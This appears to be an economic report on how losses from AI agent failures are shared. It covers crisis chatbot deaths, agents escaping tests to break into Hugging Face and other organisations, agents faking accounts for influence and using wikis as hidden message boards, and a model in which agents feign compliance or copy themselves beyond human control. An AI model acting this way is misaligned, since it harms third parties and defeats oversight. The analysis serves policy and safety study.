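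In a hypothetical example, three in 1,000 people in similar distress die within a year after good responses, and four in 1,000 die after bad ones. If 12,000 people get bad responses, 48 die, 12 of them because of those responses. Judging by averages alone, the chance that a bad response caused any particular death is only 25%. Under the usual "more likely than not" standard, the deployer therefore pays none of the 48 families.

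Chat logs can improve on the averages by showing what the chatbot wrote and how the person reacted, but the deployer holds them. Researchers at Binghamton University, quoted by CBS News, point out that harm from a chatbot's health advice leaves no record outside the platform. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had some success on 3 December, when the judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with only narrow redactions, over OpenAI's objections, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

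### One death, worked through

Suppose the phone company's suicidal customer dies after the agent offers only a payment plan, and a good response would have prevented the death. The customer's loss is $14.1 million, based on the HHS value of a statistical life. Suppose also that the family's grief, counselling and lost work amount to $1.8 million, and that emergency services and the coroner cost $100,000. The phone company loses one account, whose value rounds to zero. The total social loss is $16 million.

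Payments for a death are much smaller than that. The US government's fund for families of the victims of 11 September 2001 paid an average of about $2 million per death. Most lawsuits settle privately, so a typical figure for wrongful-death claims is hard to find. This example assumes an award of $3 million.

The family may never sue, perhaps because it does not know the conversation took place or cannot face years in court. Focal News reports that Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while investigators examined his devices. A family that does sue must prove causation and win on every other disputed issue, such as whether the company owed the customer any duty.

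| | Chance of payment | Company's expected payment | Share of the $16 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| If the family were certain to collect | 100% | $3,000,000 | 19% |
| With a 20% chance that it sues | 20% | $600,000 | 3.8% |
| And a 40% chance that it proves causation | 8% | $240,000 | 1.5% |
| And a 50% chance that it wins on everything else | 4% | $120,000 | 0.75% |

The award goes to the family, which is a third party here, and none of it can reach the customer:

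| $ million | Deployer | User | Third parties | Society |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss before compensation | 0 | 14.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Award to the family | +3.00 | 0 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Loss after compensation, if the family wins | 3.00 | 14.10 | −1.20 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss after compensation, at a 4% chance | 0.12 | 14.10 | 1.68 | 0.10 |

If the family wins, its figure turns negative because the award is larger than the $1.8 million assumed for its own loss. Part of the award compensates for the customer's loss, so the negative figure does not mean the family is better off for the death. On average, the customer bears 88% of the total, the family about 10%, and the phone company and society less than 1% each.

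The phone company could spend more on defending these suits than on damages. If each suit brings $1 million in legal fees and the chance of being sued is 20%, the expected fees are $200,000, compared with $120,000 in expected damages. A firm might therefore settle a weak claim.

### How the share could exceed 1

Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want "historic compensatory and punitive damages". Courts award punitive damages to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the loss. The US Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely be more than nine times the compensation.

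With $3 million in compensation, that guideline would allow $27 million in punitive damages, for a total of $30 million. If the family won, the phone company would pay 1.9 times the social loss. But if the family had a 4% chance of winning, the company's expected payment would be $1.2 million, or 0.075 times the social loss. For the expected payment to equal the social loss, the family would need about a 53% chance of collecting the full $30 million.

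Lost customers could add more to the deployer's share of the loss, at least if the deployer is very large. If each of 800 million users were worth $20 a year in profit, a scandal that drove away 0.1% of them for a year would cost $16 million, as much as the loss from one death. But many deaths may produce only one news story. If one death in 100 led to such a scandal, the cost would average $160,000 per death, which would add 0.01 to the deployer's share.

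In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued and before any verdict, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians and reduced poor responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The lawsuit, the press coverage and the staff's own concern may all have contributed to these changes, but the timing alone doesn't show how much each one mattered.

### Estimates of the deployer's share

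The following are this report's own estimates for one death that a better response would have prevented, with a social loss of $16 million. Like the estimates for security breaches, they leave out insurance and legal fees and assume that the deployer can pay. They also count a settlement as a win.

A lawsuit is more likely after a user kills someone else than after a user's suicide, because the police investigate the killing and may find the chat logs. But the lawsuit is harder to win, because the user chose to commit a crime and the deployer may owe no duty to strangers.

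| Low / central / high | A user dies by suicide | A user kills someone else |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the family sues | 5% / 20% / 60% | 20% / 60% / 90% |
| Chance that it proves causation | 25% / 40% / 70% | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| Chance that it wins on everything else | 40% / 50% / 70% | 20% / 30% / 60% |
| Award, $ million | 1 / 3 / 10 | 1 / 3 / 10 |
| Expected damages, $ thousand | 5 / 120 / 2,940 | 4 / 162 / 3,240 |
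| Expected fines, $ thousand | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Expected profit lost with departing customers, $ thousand | 0 / 100 / 1,000 | 0 / 200 / 2,000 |
| Total, $ thousand | 5 / 220 / 4,040 | 4 / 362 / 5,340 |
| **Deployer's share** | **under 0.001 / 0.014 / 0.25** | **under 0.001 / 0.023 / 0.33** |

The central figures for lost profit are based on a 5% chance that a suicide becomes a news story and a 10% chance that a killing does, with each story costing the deployer $2 million. The high figures are based on chances of 20% and 40%, and a cost of $5 million per story.

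The probabilities are guesses because the cases that would inform them are still in court. A few large verdicts against OpenAI would move the central estimates towards the high ones by encouraging other families to sue and other firms to settle. Rulings that ChatGPT is not a product, or that OpenAI had no duty to warn, would lower the central estimates.

The value placed on a life matters less. Using HHS's low value instead of its central one raises the central estimate of the deployer's share of the loss from a suicide to 2.6%, and using the high value lowers it to 0.9%.

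In the central estimate, when a user kills someone else, third parties bear about 98% of the loss after compensation. This example covers a single death, so it leaves out the added public costs of a mass shooting, such as replacing a school.

### The people an agent helps

An agent may prevent a death by listening to someone in crisis and then directing them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, but the deployer gains almost nothing from it. On the figures above, preventing the death saves society $16 million. If the deployer keeps a customer who brings in $100 of profit a year for ten years, it gets $1,000, or about 0.006% of the benefit.

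Courts don't award a deployer money for deaths its agent prevents, and a person who gets through a bad night has little reason to tell the company why. The potential benefits are large because so many people ask for help. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Across that many people, even a small average benefit or harm would mean many lives saved or lost.

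A deployer that pays for some deaths and earns little for preventing others has a reason to do as little as possible. Suppose one agent gives people in crisis a phone number and ends the chat, while another gives the number and keeps talking. Per million people in crisis, the first prevents 40 deaths and causes none. The second prevents 100 and causes 10, so it saves 50 more lives than the first. But at $220,000 per death, the second agent costs its deployer $2.2 million, and the 50 extra surviving customers bring in only $50,000. The deployer is financially better off with the first agent, and raising the payment per death would widen the gap. Insurers that decline to cover mental-health uses give deployers another reason to avoid these conversations.

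The figures in that example are invented, and an agent that keeps talking might just as easily do more harm than good. Deployers also have a commercial reason to keep people talking, whether or not it helps them. The Raines accuse OpenAI of putting engagement and session length ahead of their son's safety. Arshad reports that when the company released GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, users complained that the new model lacked warmth. A deployer can therefore lose customers by making its agent safer.

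## Power-seeking actions: how the loss is divided

When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's systems, the deployer's share of the loss depends mostly on whether anyone traces the break-in to the deployer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI probably bore most of the loss, because it investigated at length and delayed its own research. If nobody had traced the break-in to OpenAI, it would have borne almost none. In a catastrophe, the deployer's share is close to zero even if everyone knows whose agent caused it.

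### Power-seeking and misuse

An agent seeking power can take influence, access or resources that nobody granted it. One agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to gain influence. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it created fake accounts to simulate independent support while dealing with the maintainer of a software project.

Power-seeking actions differ from misuse because nobody asked for the access the agent takes, and usually nobody gains much from it. In misuse, a person wants the result. A criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank gains from the theft and is the obvious person to sue.

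The Hugging Face case is borderline because OpenAI had told its agents to hack. But the instruction covered only a sealed test, and as KQED puts it, "They were not told to leave the building". Nobody had granted them access to Hugging Face, so the case counts as power-seeking here.

### What the Hugging Face break-in cost

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. The agents left their test environment and, between 9 and 13 July, entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the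 tests.

OpenAI spent 3 million GPU hours on its investigation (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) cites three infrastructure experts who valued this computing at $4–15 million, with about $7 million as a safe estimate. Forlini adds that OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. If so, the investigation still left less computing for research, because chips cannot train models while they are searching logs.

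The delay to research may have cost more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company mentions "great cost" but gives no sum. Each $1 billion a year of computing left idle for two weeks would waste about $38 million. However, some of the delay was because OpenAI had also found signs that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

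Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion, replace stolen credentials, repair its systems and review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents also got into four accounts at four other services. The public reports give no cost for any of this work.

Only the first figure in the table comes from outside estimates. The others are assumptions made for this report. The research figure assumes that computing worth $1 billion a year stood idle for two weeks and that the break-in caused half of the delay.

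| Cost | Who bears it | What is known | Figure used, $ million |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Computing for OpenAI's investigation | OpenAI | $4–15 million | 7 |
| OpenAI's staff, advisers and rebuilt systems | OpenAI | No figure | 5 |
| OpenAI's delayed research | OpenAI | Two-week pause, one large run on hold | 20 |
| Hugging Face's investigation and repairs | Third party | No figure | 5 |
| Checks and repairs at other services | Third parties | Four accounts affected | 1 |
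| State investigations | Society | No figure | 2 |
| Total | | | 40 |

On these figures OpenAI bears 80% of the loss, third parties 15% and society 5%. Without the delayed research, OpenAI's part falls to 60%. If Hugging Face's own costs were $30 million rather than $5 million, OpenAI's part would be 49%. (OpenAI was also a customer of Hugging Face, but the agents did not get in through that relationship, so Hugging Face counts as a third party.)

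The table covers losses from this failure, so it leaves out new safeguards meant to prevent another. For example, OpenAI now runs monitors that use about 20% as much computing as the model activity they watch.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing so that the site's community could build defences against such attacks. OpenAI had not agreed when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* covered the request in late July, and later reports of the lawsuits mention no payment. Hugging Face did get a place in a programme that lets it use OpenAI's models without the usual restrictions, according to The Record. The $100 million would be a transfer, so it does not belong in the total. If OpenAI paid it, its costs would rise to $132 million, or 3.3 times the social loss.

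Lost trust could matter even more. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the break-in to affect the price. For a company worth as much as Anthropic at its offering, a 0.01% fall would be $150 million, nearly four times the total in the table. Nobody could detect such a small change in a stock price, so OpenAI's true share of the loss might be well above 1.

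### Two lawsuits over the break-in

Neither of the main lawsuits seeks compensation from OpenAI for Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued in September 2026. It argues that OpenAI's "unlawful and unfair business practices" diverted LASST's work and resources, and that "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions is itself unfair. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants an injunction, a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. An injunction could slow OpenAI's development considerably, which would count towards OpenAI's share of the loss even though no victim received anything.

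California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the return of any money OpenAI gained unfairly, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those cases as one violation each by both named defendants, penalties would total $400,000, or 1% of the loss in the table. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would total $88 million. Making OpenAI return unfair gains may yield little, because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale.

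No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

### Agents under test

OpenAI was testing its agents, not deploying them. It counts as the deployer here because it developed the model, ran it and chose its safeguards, but the case is an imperfect guide to what an ordinary deployer would face.

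Deployed agents should compromise infrastructure less often than the tested ones did, because OpenAI had switched off protections that its customers' agents normally have. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software around the model, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That lowers the expected loss per agent, although there are far more deployed agents than test runs.

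The costs would also be divided differently. OpenAI could shut down an unreleased model without disrupting service to customers. A freight company that shut down its agent would have to find another way to route its trucks, which would raise its share of the costs, though it would be very unlikely to spend 3 million GPU hours investigating what the agent had done. The freight company's contract might also require it to reimburse the model's developer for a third party's claim, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents and had no such contract.

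### Anthropic's incidents, and harm that nobody noticed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected.

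In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

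Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. In a later assessment, it largely withdrew that explanation, finding that the models had favoured evidence that let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm. It also revealed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

| Agents' operator | Harm began | Operator found out | Who noticed first |
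|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 July | 20 July | Hugging Face |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | The institute |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic |

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May, and staff examined the tests in response to a security alert on 27 June but did not stop them. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI discovered its own responsibility through this exchange, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

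The organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had noticed nothing. Anthropic bore none of their losses before it looked, and might never have borne any if it hadn't.

A firm that cares only about money has little reason to search its records. If a hidden break-in did $1 million of harm and would cost the firm $500,000 once known, finding it would cost the firm $500,000 plus the price of the search. Anthropic searched anyway, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It may have thought that being caught later would be worse, and it knew that many people were asking about OpenAI. A small deployer would be under much less pressure to search.

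According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state, or about a third. This is the best available clue to how often such events become public, but many of them may have harmed nobody outside the company, and the count leaves out any that OpenAI has not found. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data. Some of the harm was small but still left work for others. For example, MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* describes how OpenAI's agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, which could leave the sites to clean up.

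### Estimates for a contained incident

The following estimates are this report's own. They describe an ordinary deployer whose agent breaks into strangers' systems, costing the strangers $900,000 and public bodies $100,000. Like the earlier estimates, they leave out insurance and legal fees and assume the deployer can pay.

If somebody traces the incident to the deployer, the deployer also investigates and repairs its own systems, and the cost of this adds to the social loss. In the central estimate, the victims then have a one-in-three chance of recovering half of their loss. The central estimate for the chance of tracing, 35%, is based on the proportion in California's complaint. The central estimate for lost profit is small because the evidence shows that customers rarely punish harm to strangers, but it allows for some clients who fear they could be next.

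| $ thousand | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployer's investigation and repairs | 50 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Payments to third parties | 0 | 150 | 700 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Profit lost with departing customers | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Deployer's total cost if traced | 50 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Chance that somebody traces the incident | 10% | 35% | 90% |
| Deployer's expected cost | 5 | 175 | 1,800 |
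| Expected social loss | 1,005 | 1,105 | 1,900 |
| **Deployer's share** | **0.005** | **0.16** | **0.95** |

In the central estimate, third parties bear 77% of the loss after compensation, the deployer 14% and society 9%. Users bear nothing because all the victims are strangers. If tracing were certain, the central share would rise from 0.16 to 0.38, even if the law and customers' reactions stayed the same.

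OpenAI's 80% is near the high estimate, as one would expect for an incident that became known within days at a famous company with a lot of research to delay.

### Why the share of a catastrophe is close to zero

Suppose that agents take control of enough computers, money or infrastructure to kill a million people or more. Nothing like this has happened, so the argument has to rely on arithmetic.

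A firm's share of a loss cannot exceed its wealth divided by the loss. The table applies that cap to Anthropic, using its $1.5 trillion value at its stock offering and the $107 billion it raised. It values each death at $14.1 million, the central HHS figure.

| Deaths | Social loss, $ trillion | Upper bound, by market value | Upper bound, by cash raised |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 14 | 11% | 0.8% |
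| 100 million | 1,410 | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| 8 billion | 113,000 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

These bounds are this report's own calculations, and they use the HHS figure well beyond its purpose, which is to value small risks to Americans. A value one-tenth as large would multiply every bound by ten, but the last row would still be about 0.01% or less. The figures also omit destroyed property and everyone who would have been born later.

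Even these bounds are generous, because they assume that the firm loses everything. A disaster on this scale might leave no court to order payment and no regulator to collect a fine. Owners would still lose the value of their shares, and perhaps their lives. If 10,000 owners, managers and staff died along with everybody else, their lives, valued at $14.1 million each, would add about 0.0001 percentage points to the firm's share. An upper bound of 0.002% covers both kinds of loss in the last row.

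A firm with that share would lose $1.5 trillion if humanity went extinct, so it has a reason to avoid extinction, but it would find extinction no worse than bankruptcy. If a faster agent raised the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected social loss would be $113 billion a year. The firm would bear only about $1.5 million of that loss, so it would choose the faster agent if doing so added $2 million a year in profit.

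### A disaster that all rivals share

Competition can remove even this small restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the thinking people do. The winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster would ruin both. In the full model, the technology's value changes over time and each rival chooses when to deploy, but a simplified version with one decision shows the main result.

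Let V be the winner's prize, S what the loser gets, I the cost of deploying, p the chance of disaster and D each rival's loss in one. A firm that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't compares:

Deploy first: (1 − p)·V − p·D − I

Let the rival deploy: (1 − p)·S − p·D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − p)·(V − S) − I, which does not contain D.

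For example, let V be 100, S zero, I 10, p 30% and D 1,000. The firm's expected value is −240 if it deploys first and −300 if it waits, so it deploys and is better off by 60 than if it had waited. That difference would still be 60 if the disaster were ten times as bad. If both firms had held back, each would have had zero.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational firms deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. A firm that takes its own ruin into account can still deploy at an expected loss, because it considers only its own loss, D, when it and its rival would together lose 2D.

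The result depends on two debatable assumptions. The first is that the chance of disaster is the same whoever deploys. If it were 30% for this firm but only 20% for a more careful rival, deploying first would be worth −240 and letting the rival deploy would be worth −200, so the firm would wait. A firm that believes it is the more careful one would instead have a reason to hurry, and most leading developers probably do think of themselves as careful.

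Second, it must be true that the rival would deploy anyway. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can settle on restraint if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan answers that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that this race has already begun.

Liability can still work in Tan's model, because a penalty on the firm that deploys appears in only one of the two lines. But it has to deter the firm beforehand, since nobody could enforce it after extinction, so Tan proposes penalties for deploying a system that nobody has certified as safe. The model sets the liability at 2D, which no firm could pay if D meant extinction. In the simplified example, if uncertified deployment were always penalized, the penalty would only need to exceed 60, the gain from going first.

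Making the winner share its prize also helps. If the winner had to give the loser 43 of the 100, going first would no longer be worth the cost of deploying.

A penalty at the point of release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the July break-in, because that model was never going to be released. Europe's reporting rules may not cover it for similar reasons, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Any trigger that comes before a disaster would have to cover testing as well as release.

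Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race. OpenAI used the same phrase for the Hugging Face break-in and did slow down, pausing some training for two weeks and its largest run for longer. This is mild evidence against the prediction, though two weeks is a short pause.

### Prices that restrain agents

Pinter reaches a calmer conclusion by asking what restrains the agents rather than the firms. In that model, an agent controls an amount of computing capacity, A, and chooses how much of it, b, to divert to an unauthorised task. It maximises:

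m·Π(A − b) + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit from useful work, and m is the fraction of it that people expect to keep after allowing for a common loss. The second term is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, such as a high test score. The constants ψ and b₀ set how large that reward is and how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it.

Prices restrain the agent through Π, because widespread diversion lowers wages and so makes useful work more profitable at the margin.

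A shared risk weakens this restraint by reducing m. Suppose a common loss would destroy half of output, and its probability rises from 2% to 20%. Then m falls from 0.99 to 0.90. At unchanged prices, the agent diverts more until b₀ + b is 10% larger. That extra diversion raises the probability again, which reduces m further. The same economy can therefore settle at a low level of diversion or at a high one, where profits and consumption are low.

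Nobody has measured the numbers that determine which of these describes the real economy. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values. The models' central estimates gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion, and the shared risk added little to it "(for now)". Their adverse scenarios gave much larger losses.

These answers are a weak basis for reassurance because they are AI systems' opinions about how badly AI systems behave, and no observations of real agents support them. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and says that measuring agents' preferences properly would take careful statistical work.

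The July break-in also fits poorly with the idea that prices restrain agents. The agents were in a test and had no profit to give up. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any of its models, so honest work on them offered little reward. Prices might do more to restrain a freight company's agent if the agent places some value on the company's profit.

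### Founders who fear the disaster themselves

People who run AI companies, and their children, would also die in an extinction. As Tan notes, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A founder might therefore refuse a risk that would make financial sense for the firm.

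The founders' fear for their own lives adds little to the loss the firm counts. By the HHS value, a typical American would pay about $14 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. If each of seven founders would pay 1,000 times as much because they are so rich, together they would pay about $100,000 a year to avoid the faster agent in the earlier example. That raises the amount the firm counts from $1.5 million to $1.6 million, out of an expected loss of $113 billion.

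Concern for other people could add far more. If the founders gave everyone else's loss a thousandth of the weight they gave their own money, they would count another $113 million a year in losses, about 75 times what the firm stands to lose. So founders' concern for others is a much better safeguard than concern for their own losses. But it is harder for outsiders to check, and shareholders can replace a founder who spends too much on protecting others.

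Even a sincere founder faces the problem in Tan's model. A founder who expects a more reckless rival to deploy next month may decide that it is more responsible to deploy this month. OpenAI's slowdown after July is some evidence that leaders hold back when a danger becomes vivid, but lawsuits, a coming share sale and intruders in its own research systems also gave the company ordinary reasons to slow down.

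## Whether a larger share would make deployers choose safer agents

The billing company chooses the careful agent once its share of the loss passes 20%, but the formula behind that figure compares only agents A and B. A real company could also hide its failures, pass the work to a firm with no assets to lose, or stop using agents for the job. A larger share makes each of these options more attractive, along with the careful agent.

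The main proposals also act on different quantities:

| Measure | What it raises | Where it helps most | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Chance that victims collect damages | Breaches and break-ins that harm strangers | Crises, because causation is hard to prove |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Size of damages | Contained power-seeking | Disasters that come without warning |
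| Compulsory insurance | Assets at stake | Breaches at small firms | Losses too large for any insurer |
| Bonds posted in advance | Assets a court can reach | Small, reversible harm | Deaths and catastrophes |
| Incident reporting | Chance of detection | Power-seeking | Crises that leave no sign outside the chat |

### Strict liability and incident reporting

The law already applies strict liability to people who blast rock or keep tigers. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat developing frontier AI in much the same way. More victims would then collect damages.

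For a contained power-seeking incident, the central estimate of the deployer's share was 0.16. If strict liability let victims recover the full $900,000 whenever somebody traced the incident, the share would rise to 0.40. If a reporting rule instead revealed every incident and the law stayed the same, the share would be 0.38. With both measures it would be 0.96, because each removes an obstacle that limits the other's effect.

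Strict liability would raise the deployer's share much less after a suicide. Suppose it raised the family's chance of winning on every issue except causation from 50% to 90%. The deployer's share would rise only from 1.4% to 2.0%, because most families still wouldn't sue and most who did would fail to prove causation.

What companies must report depends heavily on how a law defines an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But it covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the bill. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft,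 is broader in one respect, because an incident need not have caused actual harm to count, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Reports of near misses would help insurers and deployers estimate how often situations that can trigger failures occur.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. Weil therefore proposes charging firms for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI causes smaller harm that a court can still make them pay for.

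Suppose the freight company's agent breaks into strangers' systems and does $1 million of damage, and one in 10,000 such break-ins would lead to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million per break-in, so the court would add $100 million to the ordinary damages. Under the Supreme Court's guideline of nine times compensation, it could add only about $9 million. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law.

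Nobody can measure the one-in-10,000 figure, and a tenfold error in it changes the award tenfold. An award of $100 million would also bankrupt most deployers. Weil's framework includes requirements for more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). But an insurer would need the same probability to set a premium.

A more serious objection is that firms might eliminate the warning shots without reducing the risk of catastrophe. An agent that avoided small break-ins but would still seize a large opportunity would cost its deployer less in damages and be just as dangerous. Weil accepts this and replies that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk, so that damages are highest where preventing the small harm also makes the disaster less likely. That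 is the right principle, but to apply it a court would need to understand the agent's behaviour better than its developer usually does.

Weil also concedes that the scheme works poorly if decision-makers expect warning shots to be rare. In an article for LawAI, Weil writes that a leading lab can't reasonably be held liable for harm that follows when its progress pushes rivals to move faster.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

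Requiring insurance puts more money at stake without requiring every deployer to be rich. Shavell gives an example in which an activity has a 10% chance of causing 100 in harm, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. The state could require assets of at least 50, because anyone with less would expect to pay less than 5 in damages and would take part for a gain of 5. But this rule would also exclude poorer people who would gain 15. If everyone must instead be able to cover the full 100, through assets or insurance, people who would gain 5 stay out, and those who would gain 15 can take part if they can afford the premium of 10.

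Such a rule would discourage low-value uses of risky AI agents while letting small firms keep the valuable uses. But if insurers can't tell A from B, insurance makes deployers less careful, and Shavell shows that a plain asset requirement may then do better. Shavell finds that these requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers already take the risk into account when they buy. That argument is weak for AI agents, because few customers know the risk.

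A bond is money that the deployer hands over before the agent starts work. It stops the owners from moving the money elsewhere before a court can reach it, though it doesn't make the deployer richer. The billing company would switch agents only if it had to post more than $100 million. If tying up money costs 3% a year, a $100 million bond would cost $3 million a year, or 15 times the $200,000 difference between the two agents. Accurately priced insurance for the same amount would cost $100,000 a year with A and $300,000 with B.

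Bonds make more sense for small losses. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the deployer posts a bond and the people an agent affects decide each period whether it may keep running. They can judge the deployer's confidence from the size of the bond. In return, the scheme caps the deployer's liability if it stays within the approved limits. The scheme excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it might suit the food wholesaler's purchasing agent but not the phone company's support agent during a crisis.

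### Penalties that reward hiding

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, without disclosing it, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. Higher damages would give firms a stronger reason to keep such incidents quiet.

Suppose a deployer discovers a break-in that will cost it $500,000 if it becomes known, and there is a 35% chance that somebody else will trace it. Reporting costs $500,000, while hiding costs $175,000 on average. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the extra penalty for hiding is more than about $930,000. If strict liability raises the cost of a known break-in to $1.25 million, the penalty has to be more than about $2.3 million. The Great American AI Act draft sets a fine of $1 million per violation for frontier developers, including for failing to report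 a hazard that an auditor finds, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That fine would be enough in the first case but not in the second. Lawmakers who raise damages therefore also need to raise the penalty for concealment or give a discount to firms that report themselves.

Agents can hide failures as well. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of agents that people copy or restrict according to how they seem to behave. A penalty, π, removes that fraction of the copies of any agent judged to be serving itself. The agents come in four types:

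- Self-directed agents ignore people's interests. They escape the penalty only when the evaluators make a mistake, which happens with probability ε, so they grow at a rate of 1 − (1 − ε)π.
- Compliant agents do what people want, which costs them a fraction c of their growth. The evaluators sometimes penalise them by mistake, so they grow at (1 − c)(1 − επ).
- Display agents pay a fraction c_D to look compliant and grow at 1 − c_D.
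- Escape agents pay a fraction c_E to copy themselves outside human control and grow at 1 − c_E.

In the paper's example, ε and c are both 0.10, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.20:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliant agents grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, agents lose more by complying than they save. Above it, compliant agents lose more to mistaken penalties than they would by pretending to comply.

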